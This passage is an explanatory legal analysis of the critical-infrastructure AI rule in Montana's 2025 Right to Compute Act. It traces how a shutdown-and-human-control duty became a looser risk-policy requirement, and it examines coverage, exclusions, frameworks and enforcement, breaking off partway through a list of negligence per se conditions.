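# The AI risk management rule for critical infrastructure in Montana's Right to Compute Act

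## What is the infrastructure rule, and how did it replace a shutdown requirement?

Section 4 of Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act applies to anyone who uses certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or a dam. They must develop a reasonable risk management policy after putting the system into use. The policy must take account of a recognised framework for managing AI risk, and a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

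The infrastructure rule, in section 4, is the only part of the Act that puts a duty on the people and companies that use AI. Almost everything else in the Act makes it harder for the state and its cities and counties to restrict computing. Section 4 imposed a much heavier duty when Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill in January 2025. It required operators to be able to switch the AI off and put people back in charge. The present wording replaced that requirement a month later.

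### The right to compute

Section 2 of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that two rights in the state constitution, the right to acquire, possess and protect property and freedom of expression, also embody a "fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". Section 3 applies this finding by requiring any government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

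Both halves of that test are broad. "Computational resources" covers nearly anything that stores, moves or processes data, from hardware and sensors to cryptography and machine learning. "Government actions" include laws, ordinances, permits and administrative practices at every level from state to town. The Act does not change federal law, and it gives no one a claim against a private company for limiting how its own staff or customers use computers.

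Lawyers call this kind of test strict scrutiny. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis from a service that tracks state legislation, describes it as the highest standard of judicial review. Courts generally reserve it for the most fundamental rights, such as freedom of speech. The government bears the burden of proof, which is seldom easy to meet.

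Most economic legislation faces a much easier test, called "rational basis" review. A court upholds a law under this test if the judge can think of any reason that connects it to a legitimate aim, whether or not the legislature had that reason in mind. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favour of the Act, treats this contrast as the whole point of the law, since Montana's lawmakers have to bring evidence where lawmakers elsewhere can rely on any reason a judge thinks of. Suppose a Montana city bans residents from running racks of computers at home because it is worried about noise and the load on its power lines. The city would very likely win under rational basis review. Under the Act's test, it would have to show that the harm is serious enough to count as a compelling interest, and that a milder measure, perhaps a limit on noise, would not deal with it.

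The Act defines a compelling government interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It gives four non-exhaustive examples. One is ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy, which is the subject of section 4. The others are addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public, protecting people (especially minors) from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and stopping the nuisances that data centres cause to their neighbours.

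The preamble gives some idea of why the law has a rule for infrastructure, which a law of this kind did not strictly need. Most of the preamble's clauses praise innovation or warn against far-reaching restrictions, but one acknowledges that technology industry leaders have said some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. That clause stayed the same throughout the legislative process, but the safeguard that seems to address it was changed.

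### The sponsor and the think tank

Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, had worked on technology law before. MultiState credits him with backing the state's data privacy law and passing the country's first "right to mine" law in 2023, which protects Bitcoin miners from undue discrimination. *Lawmakers don't want ratepayers saddled with data center costs* (Szpaller, 2026) reported that he was chairing the legislature's Energy and Technology Interim Committee by September 2026.

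The Frontier Institute, a think tank in Helena, promoted the bill. InfluenceWatch's *Frontier Institute* describes it as a group founded in 2020 that argues for lower taxes and less regulation in Montana. Its founder and chief executive, Kendall Cotton, was still arguing for the Act a year later in *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?* (Frazier and Cotton, 2026), a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare.

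When the Senate debated the bill on 28 February 2025, Zolnikov said he wanted the state to avoid siding with big technology companies against open-source developers, according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. He did not rule out regulation. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he told the paper, contrasting this with states that were "basically trying to ban everything". He was then co-sponsoring three such narrow bills by Representative Jill Cohenour, a Democrat, which covered health insurers' use of AI in decisions about care, rights over a person's name and likeness, and real and fabricated sexual images.

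### The bill as introduced

The infrastructure rule also began as a narrow but demanding restriction. Section 4 of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Zolnikov introduced it on 24 January, set requirements for the deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses the system. If an AI system fully or partly controlled a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer had to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". When carrying out a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider the disruption it might cause. The deployer also had to implement, test and annually review a risk management policy, which needed a fallback mechanism and a redundancy and mitigation plan so that the facility could keep running without the AI.

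Zolnikov then asked for an amendment to his own bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). The amendment replaced all three parts with the present rule. The Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee approved the amended bill on 25 February. The two versions compare as follows.

| Matter | As introduced, 24 January 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems within the rule | Any AI system that controls a facility in whole or in part | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
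| Switching off | Deployer must be able to disable the AI's control | No duty |
| Human control | Must be able to return within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Disruption from a full shutdown | Deployer must consider it, as appropriate | No duty |
| Risk management policy | Deployer must implement one | Deployer must develop one, after deploying the system |
| Testing | Required | No duty |
| Review | Every year | No duty |
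| Contents of the policy | Fallback mechanism; redundancy and mitigation plan | No list; the policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |
| Plans under federal requirements | No provision | Count as compliance |

The committee replaced a requirement that could be tested with a requirement for a written policy. Under the first version, an operator could demonstrate compliance by, for example, turning off a water system's AI and checking that water still flowed. The enacted wording is also weaker because a company can "develop" a policy without implementing it. An operator may still build an off switch and write a fallback into its policy, but section 4 no longer requires either.

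The amendment added two requirements that were not in the introduced bill. The policy must be "reasonable", which gives a court or an official a standard to judge it by. It must also consider guidance from the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an international standard that the Act calls "ISO/IEC 4200" (evidently ISO/IEC 42001), or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The amendment therefore gave operators a starting point, but removed the specific things they had to achieve.

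As introduced, the rule applied to every AI system in control of a facility. The amendment also limited it to "critical" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", and exempted a long list of routine tools. MultiState compared the two versions soon after the signing and wrote that the change had "softened" the regulation of these systems.

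The committee rewrote the first of the four compelling interests to match. In the introduced bill, that interest was ensuring that AI-controlled facilities "can be shut down" and returned to human control. The committee changed it to ensuring that such a facility develops a risk management policy. The earlier wording was already loose. Section 4 referred to disabling the AI's control over a facility, whereas the list of interests, read literally, referred to shutting down the facility itself, which is a very different event for a water treatment plant or a dam. The bill's short title had the same ambiguity, and no one updated it. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), the bill's page on a legislative tracking service, still lists the Act as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

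### A wider set of reasons to regulate

The introduced bill allowed restrictions on the right to compute only for a compelling government interest "in public health or safety", a phrase that appeared in the findings, the operative test and the definition. The enacted law also drops the phrase from all three and refers simply to protecting the public.

The committee removed the phrase at the same stage as the shutdown duty. The second version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) incorporates the committee's changes, and LegiScan lists no later amendment by either chamber. After the House vote, the bill went straight to enrolling, the preparation of the final text, without returning to the Senate for agreement to new wording. The Daily Montanan, reporting on the Senate debate three days after the committee vote, quoted the test without the phrase.

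Its removal gave the government somewhat more room to justify restrictions. Under the first version, an official defending a restriction would have had to tie it to health or safety. That requirement was a poor fit for two of the bill's own examples, fraud and deepfakes, which often harm a person's finances or reputation. Under the enacted version, any interest in protecting the public can qualify if it is weighty enough. The enacted version also omits "fee" from the list of government actions it covers, though a law or ordinance that imposes a fee might still fall under the remaining words. The bill that left the Senate therefore required less of infrastructure operators than the one Zolnikov had introduced, and it also restricted the state slightly less.

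### Who wanted the change

The available record does not show who asked for the new section 4, or why. The amendment lists Zolnikov as the requester and Jason Mohr as the drafter, without explanation. LegiScan dates the Senate committee's hearing to 30 January, but that seems to be the day staff logged it. *SB 212* (FastDemocracy, 2025), on another tracking service, lists the hearing for 4 February at 3 p.m. in Room 405. Neither history names a witness or reports an argument from the hearing or from the committee's 25 February meeting. There also seem to be no staff papers that explain the change, as *Senate Bill 212* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025), a page of the Montana Free Press guide to the session, lists no fiscal or legal note for the bill.

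There is only circumstantial evidence for why Zolnikov replaced the shutdown duty. A lighter rule fits his general outlook. After the signing he told Pluribus News, in a remark that MultiState quotes, that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering" and that the result was unfair to business. A lighter rule also fits the politics of that spring. According to MultiState, the push for broad state regulation of AI was slowing, partly because of worry about Chinese competition and partly because of the change of policy in Washington under President Trump. The clause on federal plans would suit operators that already answer to federal regulators, and a utility or its lobbyist may have asked for it, but this is a guess that nothing in the bill's papers confirms. In his published remarks from the Senate debate, Zolnikov does not discuss the shutdown duty he had just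 removed.

### Passage

The amended bill met no recorded opposition until it reached the House floor. The Senate committee approved it 13 to 0, and the full Senate approved it 50 to 0 on both 28 February and 1 March. The House Business and Labor Committee approved it 20 to 0 on 21 March.

The parties then divided in the House, which passed the bill by 61 to 39 on 27 March and by 61 to 38 the next day, with one member absent. According to Olness and Dietrich, all 58 Republicans and three Democrats voted in favour both times. Eight Democrats had supported the bill in the House committee a week earlier, so at least five of them changed their votes, although the text had not changed since. The reason is not clear from the vote counts. It is hard to attribute the split to the loss of the shutdown duty alone, because all 18 Democratic senators had voted for the bill after that duty was removed.

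Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed the bill on 16 April 2025. According to MultiState, this made Montana the first state to enact a right to compute. The Act took effect immediately and became chapter 150 of that year's laws. The infrastructure rule is now section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), and it still contains the wrong ISO number. The section is in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property.

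## Which facilities and AI systems does the rule cover?

The infrastructure rule applies only if the facility is of a listed kind, AI controls it "in whole or in part", the AI is "critical", and a deployer is using the AI. An operator can check the facility against a list, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI is critical, because that depends on a phrase the Act never defines.

### The list of facilities

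The Act takes its list of facilities from a trespass law. The Montana Legislature's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) gives "critical infrastructure facility" the meaning it has in section 82-1-601 of the code, part of a 2021 law that punishes people who break into infrastructure or damage it. Under the Montana Legislature's *HB 481*, a person who trespasses at a fenced or signposted site and intends to damage it faces up to 18 months in prison. Deliberate damage of more than $1,500 can bring 30 years. Lawmakers therefore wrote the list to protect places from intruders, not to identify where a faulty AI system could hurt people.

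The current list, in the Montana Legislature's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025), has 22 entries. Many concern energy: refineries, power plants, substations, transmission lines, gas storage, pipelines and the aboveground parts of oil and gas wells. Others cover water treatment and wastewater plants, pump stations, regulated dams, telephone and broadband networks, rail yards, trucking terminals, chemical factories and mines. The list also includes prisons and military installations, and construction sites for listed facilities count too.

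The trespass law's list of facilities applies regardless of size, so it includes a village pump station as well as a large power plant. The law separately defines "critical infrastructure" as assets so vital to the United States that their loss would be debilitating, but its definition of a facility does not repeat that test.

Lawmakers changed the list in the same session that produced the Right to Compute Act. The Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) added broadband and wired communications to an entry that had covered only cable television. It also removed a condition that any of the 22 kinds of facility counted only if a fence or similar barrier completely enclosed it, or if signs clearly forbade entry. The condition made sense in a trespass law, because fences and signs warn people to stay out, but it would have been odd in the infrastructure rule, where it would have exempted a water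 plant with no fence or signs from the duty to write a policy. The bill does not mention AI, so its effect on the rule was probably accidental.

The list does not include data centres, hospitals, banks or traffic signals. The entry for electrical facilities might still cover a data centre's own substation or generating plant, but not the rest of the data centre. A loosely worded clause outside the 22 entries, which also has the fence-or-sign condition, covers parts of pipelines, tanks, railroad facilities "or other facility". Read literally, those last words could cover any fenced building, including a hospital. A court would more likely limit them to places that resemble pipelines, tanks and railroads, because otherwise the 22 entries would hardly be necessary.

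One entry on the list no longer has any effect. It covers sites identified and regulated under a federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, and CISA, the agency that ran it, says in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* that it can no longer enforce the standards. The programme had not returned by September 2026, when the GAO, Congress's audit office, published *Chemical Security* (2026). According to the GAO, the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities nationwide in 2023. House Bill 257 nevertheless left the entry in place. Chemical manufacturers have their own entry and are still covered, but a site that only stores dangerous chemicals may no longer be.

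### Control "in whole or in part"

The Montana Legislature did not define "controlled", but the words "in part" mean that an AI system does not have to run the entire facility. An AI system that sets the speed of a plant's pumps while staff operate everything else controls the plant in part.

It is harder to tell whether the rule covers AI systems that only give advice. Suppose an AI system recommends a pump speed and an operator types it in. In the usual sense, the operator is in control. But the definition of critical AI includes systems that are only a "substantial factor" in a decision, which suggests that the legislature had advisory systems in mind too. The facility's lawyer could argue that the two conditions are separate, and that a system can influence a decision without controlling anything. That argument is weaker if staff accept every recommendation without checking it.

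### What makes an AI system critical

The Act's definition of an AI system covers only systems based on machine learning, which derive their behaviour from data. A controller that opens a valve whenever a tank falls below a level chosen by an engineer follows a fixed rule, so the definition excludes it, however much damage it could do. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a law on AI and discrimination, used the broader term "machine-based".

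Whether a machine learning system is critical depends on its role in a "consequential decision". The Act does not define this phrase, as MultiState pointed out soon after the signing.

Colorado's law did define "consequential decision", as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer receives education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. That definition covered software that turned down loan applications but generally not software that opened valves.

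The Colorado law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the old law was due to start on 30 June. The new one starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. DLA Piper (2026) calls the new definition of the key phrase largely consistent with the old one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still limits the phrase to decisions about a consumer, in seven areas that no longer include legal services.

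"Consequential decision" could therefore mean two things in Montana's law. On the "consumer reading", it has the same meaning as in Colorado, and an AI system that opens the gates of a dam is not critical because it makes no decisions about a particular person's job or loan. On the "ordinary reading", a consequential decision is one with important consequences, so the dam's AI system is clearly critical.

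One argument for the consumer reading is that the Act's wording comes from other laws, and when a legislature copies a technical phrase, courts often assume that it wanted the technical meaning. The Act's exclusions fit this account. They name spell-checkers and robocall filters, which few people would expect to run a power plant, so the list looks as if it was written for some other kind of law. An operator could also argue that because the Act exists to limit burdens on computing, a court should resolve doubts about a duty in favour of whoever would have to carry it out.

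The text better supports the ordinary reading. Montana's drafter took the phrase without its definition, and also seems to have removed the word "consumer". A similar bill in Virginia exempted certain technology that communicates "with consumers in natural language", while Montana's version refers only to communicating "in natural language". The title in the Montana Legislature's committee amendment refers to infrastructure facilities controlled by "an artificial intelligence system", and nothing in it suggests that the rule concerns loans or jobs. The exclusions don't settle the matter, because the European Union (EU) has some of the same ones in a law that does cover infrastructure. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

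The consumer reading would also leave the rule almost nothing to govern, because an AI system would have to both control a facility and make decisions about individuals. A hiring tool at a power plant would not qualify because it does not control the plant, and neither would the dam's gate controller, which makes no decisions about individuals. A few systems might do both. One could decide which prisoners to release and open the doors for them. Another could shut off water to households that have not paid, if a city's water supply counts as an essential government service. The legislature is unlikely to have written a section on critical infrastructure for cases like these, and courts usually try to avoid an interpretation that makes a section pointless.

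For these reasons, a court would probably choose the ordinary reading. MultiState also seems to assume this reading when it describes the rule as covering critical decisions at facilities vital to the public. But the reading has no clear boundary, because almost every adjustment at a refinery has some consequence and the Act does not specify how serious the consequence must be. A company that wanted to avoid the rule would also have a reasonable argument for the consumer reading.

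### The exclusions

A system that falls within one of the Act's exclusions is not critical, even if it makes consequential decisions. The table compares these exclusions with those in Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, Colorado's 2024 law and the Virginia bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025.

| Exclusion | EU | Colorado, 2024 | Virginia, as introduced | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
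| Improving finished human work | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preparatory tasks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Yes, with human review | Yes, with human review | Yes | Yes |
| Listed tools, such as firewalls and spreadsheets | No | Yes, unless they help make a consequential decision | Yes | Yes |
| Chat systems with an acceptable use policy | No | Yes, unless they help make a consequential decision | Yes | Yes |

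The four task exclusions come originally from the EU law, but Montana's wording most likely came through Virginia's bill or one very like it. *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, has the same four tasks and the same "machine learning-based" definition of an AI system. Its list of exempt tools is nearly identical, although Montana added search engines and left out video games and autonomous vehicles. The Virginia and Montana texts both refer to a preparatory task for "an assessment relevant to a consequential decision", where the EU law refers to its own list of high-risk uses. The timing also fits, because Virginia's bill appeared on 7 January 2025, seven weeks before the Montana committee added the exclusions. This is an inference from the wording, as none of the Montana bill's papers names a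 source.

Montana's exclusions are broader than the European ones because they have no condition about the risk of harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the EU's list of high-risk uses can escape that label only if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The difference matters most for a "narrow procedural task", which the Act does not define. "Procedural" is better read as clerical work, such as sorting documents, but nothing in the Act confirms this. An operator could therefore argue that a system which adjusts one valve to reach a target set by staff performs a narrow procedural task, even if a mistake could poison people. European operators can consult draft guidelines from the European Commission, which give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk.

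The exclusion for preparatory tasks raises a similar problem. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand prepares for a decision about which generators to run. If staff always follow the forecast, it may also be a substantial factor in that decision, and Montana did not define "substantial factor" either. Colorado's 2024 definition included output that assists in a decision and can change its outcome. Virginia's was much narrower and covered only output used without human review or without meaningful thought. If an engineer carefully checks an AI system's recommendations before acting on them, the system would meet Colorado's definition but not Virginia's.

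Cybersecurity tools are exempt whatever they do. Colorado's 2024 law withdrew the exemption from any listed tool that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, but Montana did not copy this limit. An AI security system that detects an intruder on a power plant's network and automatically disconnects the controls would be exempt even if it shut the plant down by mistake. "Networking" technology is also exempt, which could take much of what AI might control at a telephone exchange or a broadband provider out of the rule, although both are on the list of facilities.

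Chat systems are exempt if an acceptable use policy prohibits them from generating unlawful content. This condition is easy to meet because it concerns what the system may write, not what equipment it can operate. Colorado's 2026 law is stricter, exempting a chat system only if the policy prohibits using its output in consequential decisions and no one markets or intends the system for that purpose.

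Montana's wording may also have accidentally created a loophole. Virginia's exemption was for technology that communicates in natural language to give information, "making referrals or recommendations, and answering questions". Montana changed "making" to "makes" and "answering" to "answers", and joined the items with "or". Read literally, the clause exempts any technology that "makes referrals or recommendations" and has the right policy, even if it doesn't communicate in natural language. That would exempt most AI systems that give advice in a control room. A court would probably limit the exemption to chat systems, since the rest of the clause describes them.

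### Who counts as a deployer

A deployer can be an individual, a company or any "other organization", with no minimum size. A developer that only sells the software has no duty under the rule, because it does not use the software itself. When a contractor runs an AI system for a plant's owner, both may be deployers, and they have to decide between themselves who writes the policy because the Act does not specify this.

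The rule probably covers public bodies too, though this is less certain. The question matters because the list includes water plants and prisons. A city could argue that the rule covers only private users, because the Act defines "government entity" separately and does not mention it in the definition of a deployer. But the words "other organization" naturally include a city. Virginia's bill expressly excluded governments from its definition of a person, and Montana's drafter included no such exception. It would also be strange to list prisons but exempt the state that runs them.

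### An invented example: a city water plant

For example, a Montana city might use three AI systems, all based on machine learning, at its water treatment plant. One sets the chlorine dose, another flags odd sensor readings for staff, and the third is a chat assistant that answers staff questions about manuals and procedures. The plant is on the list whether or not it has a fence, and the city is probably a deployer.

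The dosing system is the most likely to fall under the rule. It changes the dose without waiting for approval, so it partly controls the plant. Its decisions are consequential on the ordinary reading, because too little chlorine can leave dangerous germs in the water. The city would then have to develop a risk management policy. It could resist by arguing for the consumer reading, under which the system makes no decision about any individual, or by calling dosing a narrow procedural task. If the city instead had an operator approve each dose, it could also argue that the AI controls no part of the plant.

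The system that flags odd readings is probably outside the rule because it only alerts people, who then decide what to do. The city could also describe the system's work as preparatory. It could not easily rely on the exclusion for detecting patterns, because that exclusion covers patterns in decision-making and this system looks for patterns in water readings. If engineers later allowed the system to close the intake automatically after an alarm, it would partly control the plant, and its work would no longer be just preparatory.

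The rule does not cover the chat assistant as long as it only answers questions, because it controls no equipment, so it does not need the exemption for chat systems. The exemption would matter if the city connected the assistant to the pumps so that staff could change the flow by typing a request. The assistant would then control part of the plant, but the city could claim the exemption because the assistant would still communicate in natural language under an acceptable use policy. A court would have to decide whether a system that also controls pumps still has the purpose of "providing users with information".

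## What must the policy contain, and who checks it?

If the city accepts that the rule covers the AI system that sets its chlorine dose, it must develop a risk management policy. Section 2-10-205, as published by the Montana Legislature, is only two sentences long, so it gives the city little guidance.

### The wording of the duty

The deployer "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system", but it does not have to implement, test or review the policy. The city also does not have to train its staff in the policy, file it with anyone, publish it or show it to the people who drink the water.

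The Act does not define "policy". The international standard that it tries to cite, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), defines a policy as the "intentions and direction" that an organisation's top management formally expresses. Under that definition, a single page signed by the head of the water department could be enough, though the words "risk management" imply that the page must at least identify some risks and explain how the city plans to deal with them.

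Because the rule calls for the policy "after deploying the system," the city may run the dosing system on the public supply before writing down its risks, and the rule sets no deadline. A court would probably expect the policy within a reasonable time, as courts often do when a law gives no date, but it is unclear whether that means a month or a year. Read literally, the phrase would also exclude a policy finished before the system went live. A court would be very unlikely to penalize a city for finishing early, and the city could readopt the policy on the first day of operation. The phrase usefully covers operators that were already using AI when the Act took effect in April 2025, since they too have deployed their systems.

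The rule's most demanding requirement is that the policy be "reasonable." What counts as reasonable presumably depends on the danger, so a refinery would need a fuller policy than a village pump station. A resident could argue that a policy for a chlorine system is reasonable only if it explains how staff take over when the system fails. The city would reply that the legislature struck a requirement for a fallback mechanism from the bill, and that Montana's code bars judges from inserting into a statute what the legislature has omitted. But that requirement applied to every facility, and striking it does not mean that no facility needs a fallback. The resident seems to have the better argument, because "reasonable" would otherwise add very little to the rule.

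The policy must also be one that "considers guidance and standards" in a recognised framework. Considering a framework requires much less than complying with it. The city could read the NIST framework, decide that most of it does not suit a small water plant, and write down why. The grammatical subject of "considers" is the policy, so the document itself should probably show which framework the city used. Whether a single sentence naming the framework is enough depends again on what is reasonable.

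### The NIST framework at the water plant

NIST released its framework for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The central part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), describes what an organisation should achieve under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These have 72 subcategories. According to NIST's summary, govern applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the other three can apply to a particular system.

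To govern the risk, the city decides who is responsible for it. NIST expects executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation to keep an inventory of its AI systems and decide how often to review them. At the water plant, the utility's director might approve the dosing system, and one operator on each shift might have the authority to override it. The city would also plan for a failure by its supplier, which matters a great deal if the supplier runs the dosing software on its own servers.

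Mapping means working out what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could hurt. The city would estimate how likely the system is to add too much or too little chlorine, and how serious each mistake would be. NIST also asks for a record of the system's "knowledge limits". If the developer trained the system only on data from ordinary years, the city should note that the data didn't cover the muddy water that follows a flood or a wildfire. After mapping, the city should know enough to make a first decision about whether to use the system.

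The measure function covers testing and monitoring. NIST recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions like those they will work in. For several months, the city could let the system recommend doses while the old controller still ran the pumps, and then compare the recommendations with the controller's doses. It could also feed the system readings from a broken sensor to check whether it detects the fault. Under one subcategory, an organisation should demonstrate that the system can "fail safely", particularly outside its knowledge limits. For the dosing system, this might mean sounding an alarm and returning control of the pumps to the old controller.

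To manage the risks, the city ranks them and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. NIST suggests considering alternatives that do not use AI. It also calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not perform as intended, and for people who know they are responsible for using them. This is close to the shutdown duty that the Senate committee removed, so a city that reads the framework will still come across the idea of shutting a system down. The same function covers recovering from incidents and telling the affected community about them, so the policy might explain how the city would warn residents about a bad dose.

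The framework would be hard to enforce even if the Act required compliance with it. NIST states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organisations choose among the categories, so there is no fixed standard to meet. The framework also calls for much of the mapping and some of the testing to happen before anyone relies on the system, whereas the Act's duty begins only afterwards. A city that waits until then can still switch the system off, but it will already have exposed its residents to risks it should have studied first.

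### The "latest version"

The rule refers to the "latest version" of the NIST framework. As of early December 2026, that was version 1.0, though NIST was revising it, according to its website. Operators with existing policies will probably not have to rewrite them when the revision is published, because the phrase most naturally means the latest version when the policy is written, and the rule contains no duty to update.

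NIST has also started work on guidance that would suit these operators much better. A concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, announced a profile for critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026. A profile applies the general framework to a particular sector or kind of AI. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. The planned profile will address the need for "fail-safe operation" and for "graceful degradation", which means that a system with a fault loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. A city would want its chlorine system to work like one of the note's examples, an AI system that optimises a process and alerts human supervisors when conditions become unfavourable.

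The note is only a plan, however, and no draft of the profile had appeared by early December 2026. It is also unclear whether the profile would be part of the framework's "latest version" or a separate document. This may matter little in practice, because an operator could cite the profile as another recognised framework.

The framework may also get a new name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs NIST to use the term "super intelligence", and the agency is changing its communications to match. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old name. If NIST renames the framework, a court would almost certainly treat the renamed document as the latest version.

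### ISO/IEC 42001 and the alternatives

ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, is stricter than the NIST framework because it sets requirements, worded with "shall", rather than offering outcomes from which an organisation may choose. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat its risks, and examine how its AI could affect individuals and society. It must also carry out internal audits, hold management reviews and correct its failures. Its "statement of applicability" lists the safeguards it has chosen and justifies leaving out others.

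BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the British standards body, calls the standard "certifiable", so an organisation can also seek certification. The city could show a court its certificate. But the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate would be evidence that the city has a process for finding dosing errors, not that the doses are right. Certification also costs money, and the Montana rule does not require it, since the city only has to consider the standard.

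The Act misprints ISO/IEC 42001 as "ISO/IEC 4200", and the law firm Orrick repeats the error in its tracker of AI laws. The misprint should do little harm, because the Act describes the document as an AI standard, while the actual ISO 4200 covers the dimensions and weights of steel tubes. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably also qualify under the rule's last option, "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

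That option gives operators a wide choice, because the Act does not specify who must recognise the framework or how widely. The recognition need not come from the United States, so a foreign government's framework could qualify. So could ISO/IEC 23894, a separate international standard that gives guidance on AI risk. An operator could not rely on a framework it wrote for itself, or on a general risk management standard unrelated to AI. It could look for the least demanding framework that qualifies, but it would gain little, since it does not have to comply with any of them.

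### Plans prepared for the federal government

The rule's second sentence reads: "A plan prepared under federal requirements constitutes compliance with this section." This is clearly meant to spare operators from writing two documents about the same risks. But it does not require the federal plan to address AI, and the word "reasonable" appears only in the first sentence.

Federal water law shows what this could mean in practice. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a community water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks and prepare an emergency response plan. It must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done both, and review the assessment and plan every five years. The assessment covers the resilience of computers and other automated systems, and the plan must include cybersecurity strategies.

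The threats named in the federal law, however, are malevolent acts and natural hazards. A hacker who changes the chlorine dose commits a malevolent act, so the city's plan should cover that. If an AI system misreads a dirty sensor and cuts the dose, the error is neither. A city could therefore prepare a full federal plan without considering one of the most ordinary ways its dosing system could fail.

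Under a literal reading, that plan would still satisfy the Montana rule. Water systems had to prepare their first plans under the 2018 law in 2020 and 2021, so a city could satisfy the rule with a plan written years before it bought the AI system, and before the Act existed. A water system that serves 3,300 people or fewer has no such plan to rely on, so a small town might have to write a policy about AI when a larger city would not.

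The problem is even clearer with another federal plan, the "risk management plan" that a plant generally has to file with the EPA under Clean Air Act rules if it keeps more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine gas in one process. That plan deals with accidental releases of the gas and need not mention AI, yet it has almost the same name as the document the Montana rule requires.

A court could avoid these results by reading the second sentence in light of the first, so that only a federal plan about the risks of the facility's AI would count. The section's purpose supports this reading, but its text does not state this limit, and the instruction not to insert what the legislature omitted favours the operator. The outcome might depend on the plan. The emergency response plan has a fair chance of counting because it at least draws on an assessment of the plant's automated controls. A judge would be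 less likely to accept a plan for gas leaks as a plan for managing AI.

### Who can enforce the rule

As enacted, the Act names no regulator for the infrastructure rule and sets no penalty for breaking it. It gives no official the power to inspect policies or write more detailed requirements, and it gives no one a right to sue. An agency that already licenses or inspects a facility might ask to see the policy as part of that work. The Act's list of compelling interests, which includes such policies, would help the agency defend the request, but its authority to make the request would have to come from another law.

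Residents might try to enforce the rule themselves by arguing that the Act implies a right to sue, but Montana's courts have rejected similar arguments. In *Lyman Creek, LLC v. City of Bozeman* (2019), as summarised by Justia, a company accused the city of using water without a permit and asked a court to stop it. The Montana Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Laurie McKinnon, held that the company had no implied right to enforce the state's Water Use Act. Justia also reports that in *Ibsen v. Caring for Montanans* (2016), the court did not let a policyholder sue under the state's law on unfair insurance practices.

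State officials can enforce those laws, but not the Right to Compute Act. A resident could argue that the infrastructure rule would be meaningless if no one could enforce it. The city could answer that the legislature knew how to create a right to sue and chose not to. Given the earlier decisions, the city would probably win.

If a city owns the plant, a resident might instead ask for a writ of mandate, a court order that makes a public body carry out a clear legal duty. The city would reply that its duty is not clear, because the Act does not define "consequential decision", the term on which the whole rule depends.

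### The rule in a negligence case

The rule is more likely to matter after an accident. Someone made ill by the chlorine system could sue for negligence (careless conduct that causes harm) without relying on the Act for a right to sue. The court would then have to decide whether the missing policy helped to prove carelessness.

Montana recognises a doctrine called negligence per se. Enjuris, a legal information site, explains that under this doctrine a breach of certain statutes automatically establishes that the defendant owed the injured person a duty and failed in it. The injured person still has to prove that the failure caused the harm. The Montana Supreme Court's decision in *Edie v. Gray* (2005) is a standard authority for the test, which has five conditions:

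1. The defendant violated a particular statute.
2. The legislature enacted the statute to protect a specific class of people.
3. The injured person belongs to that class.
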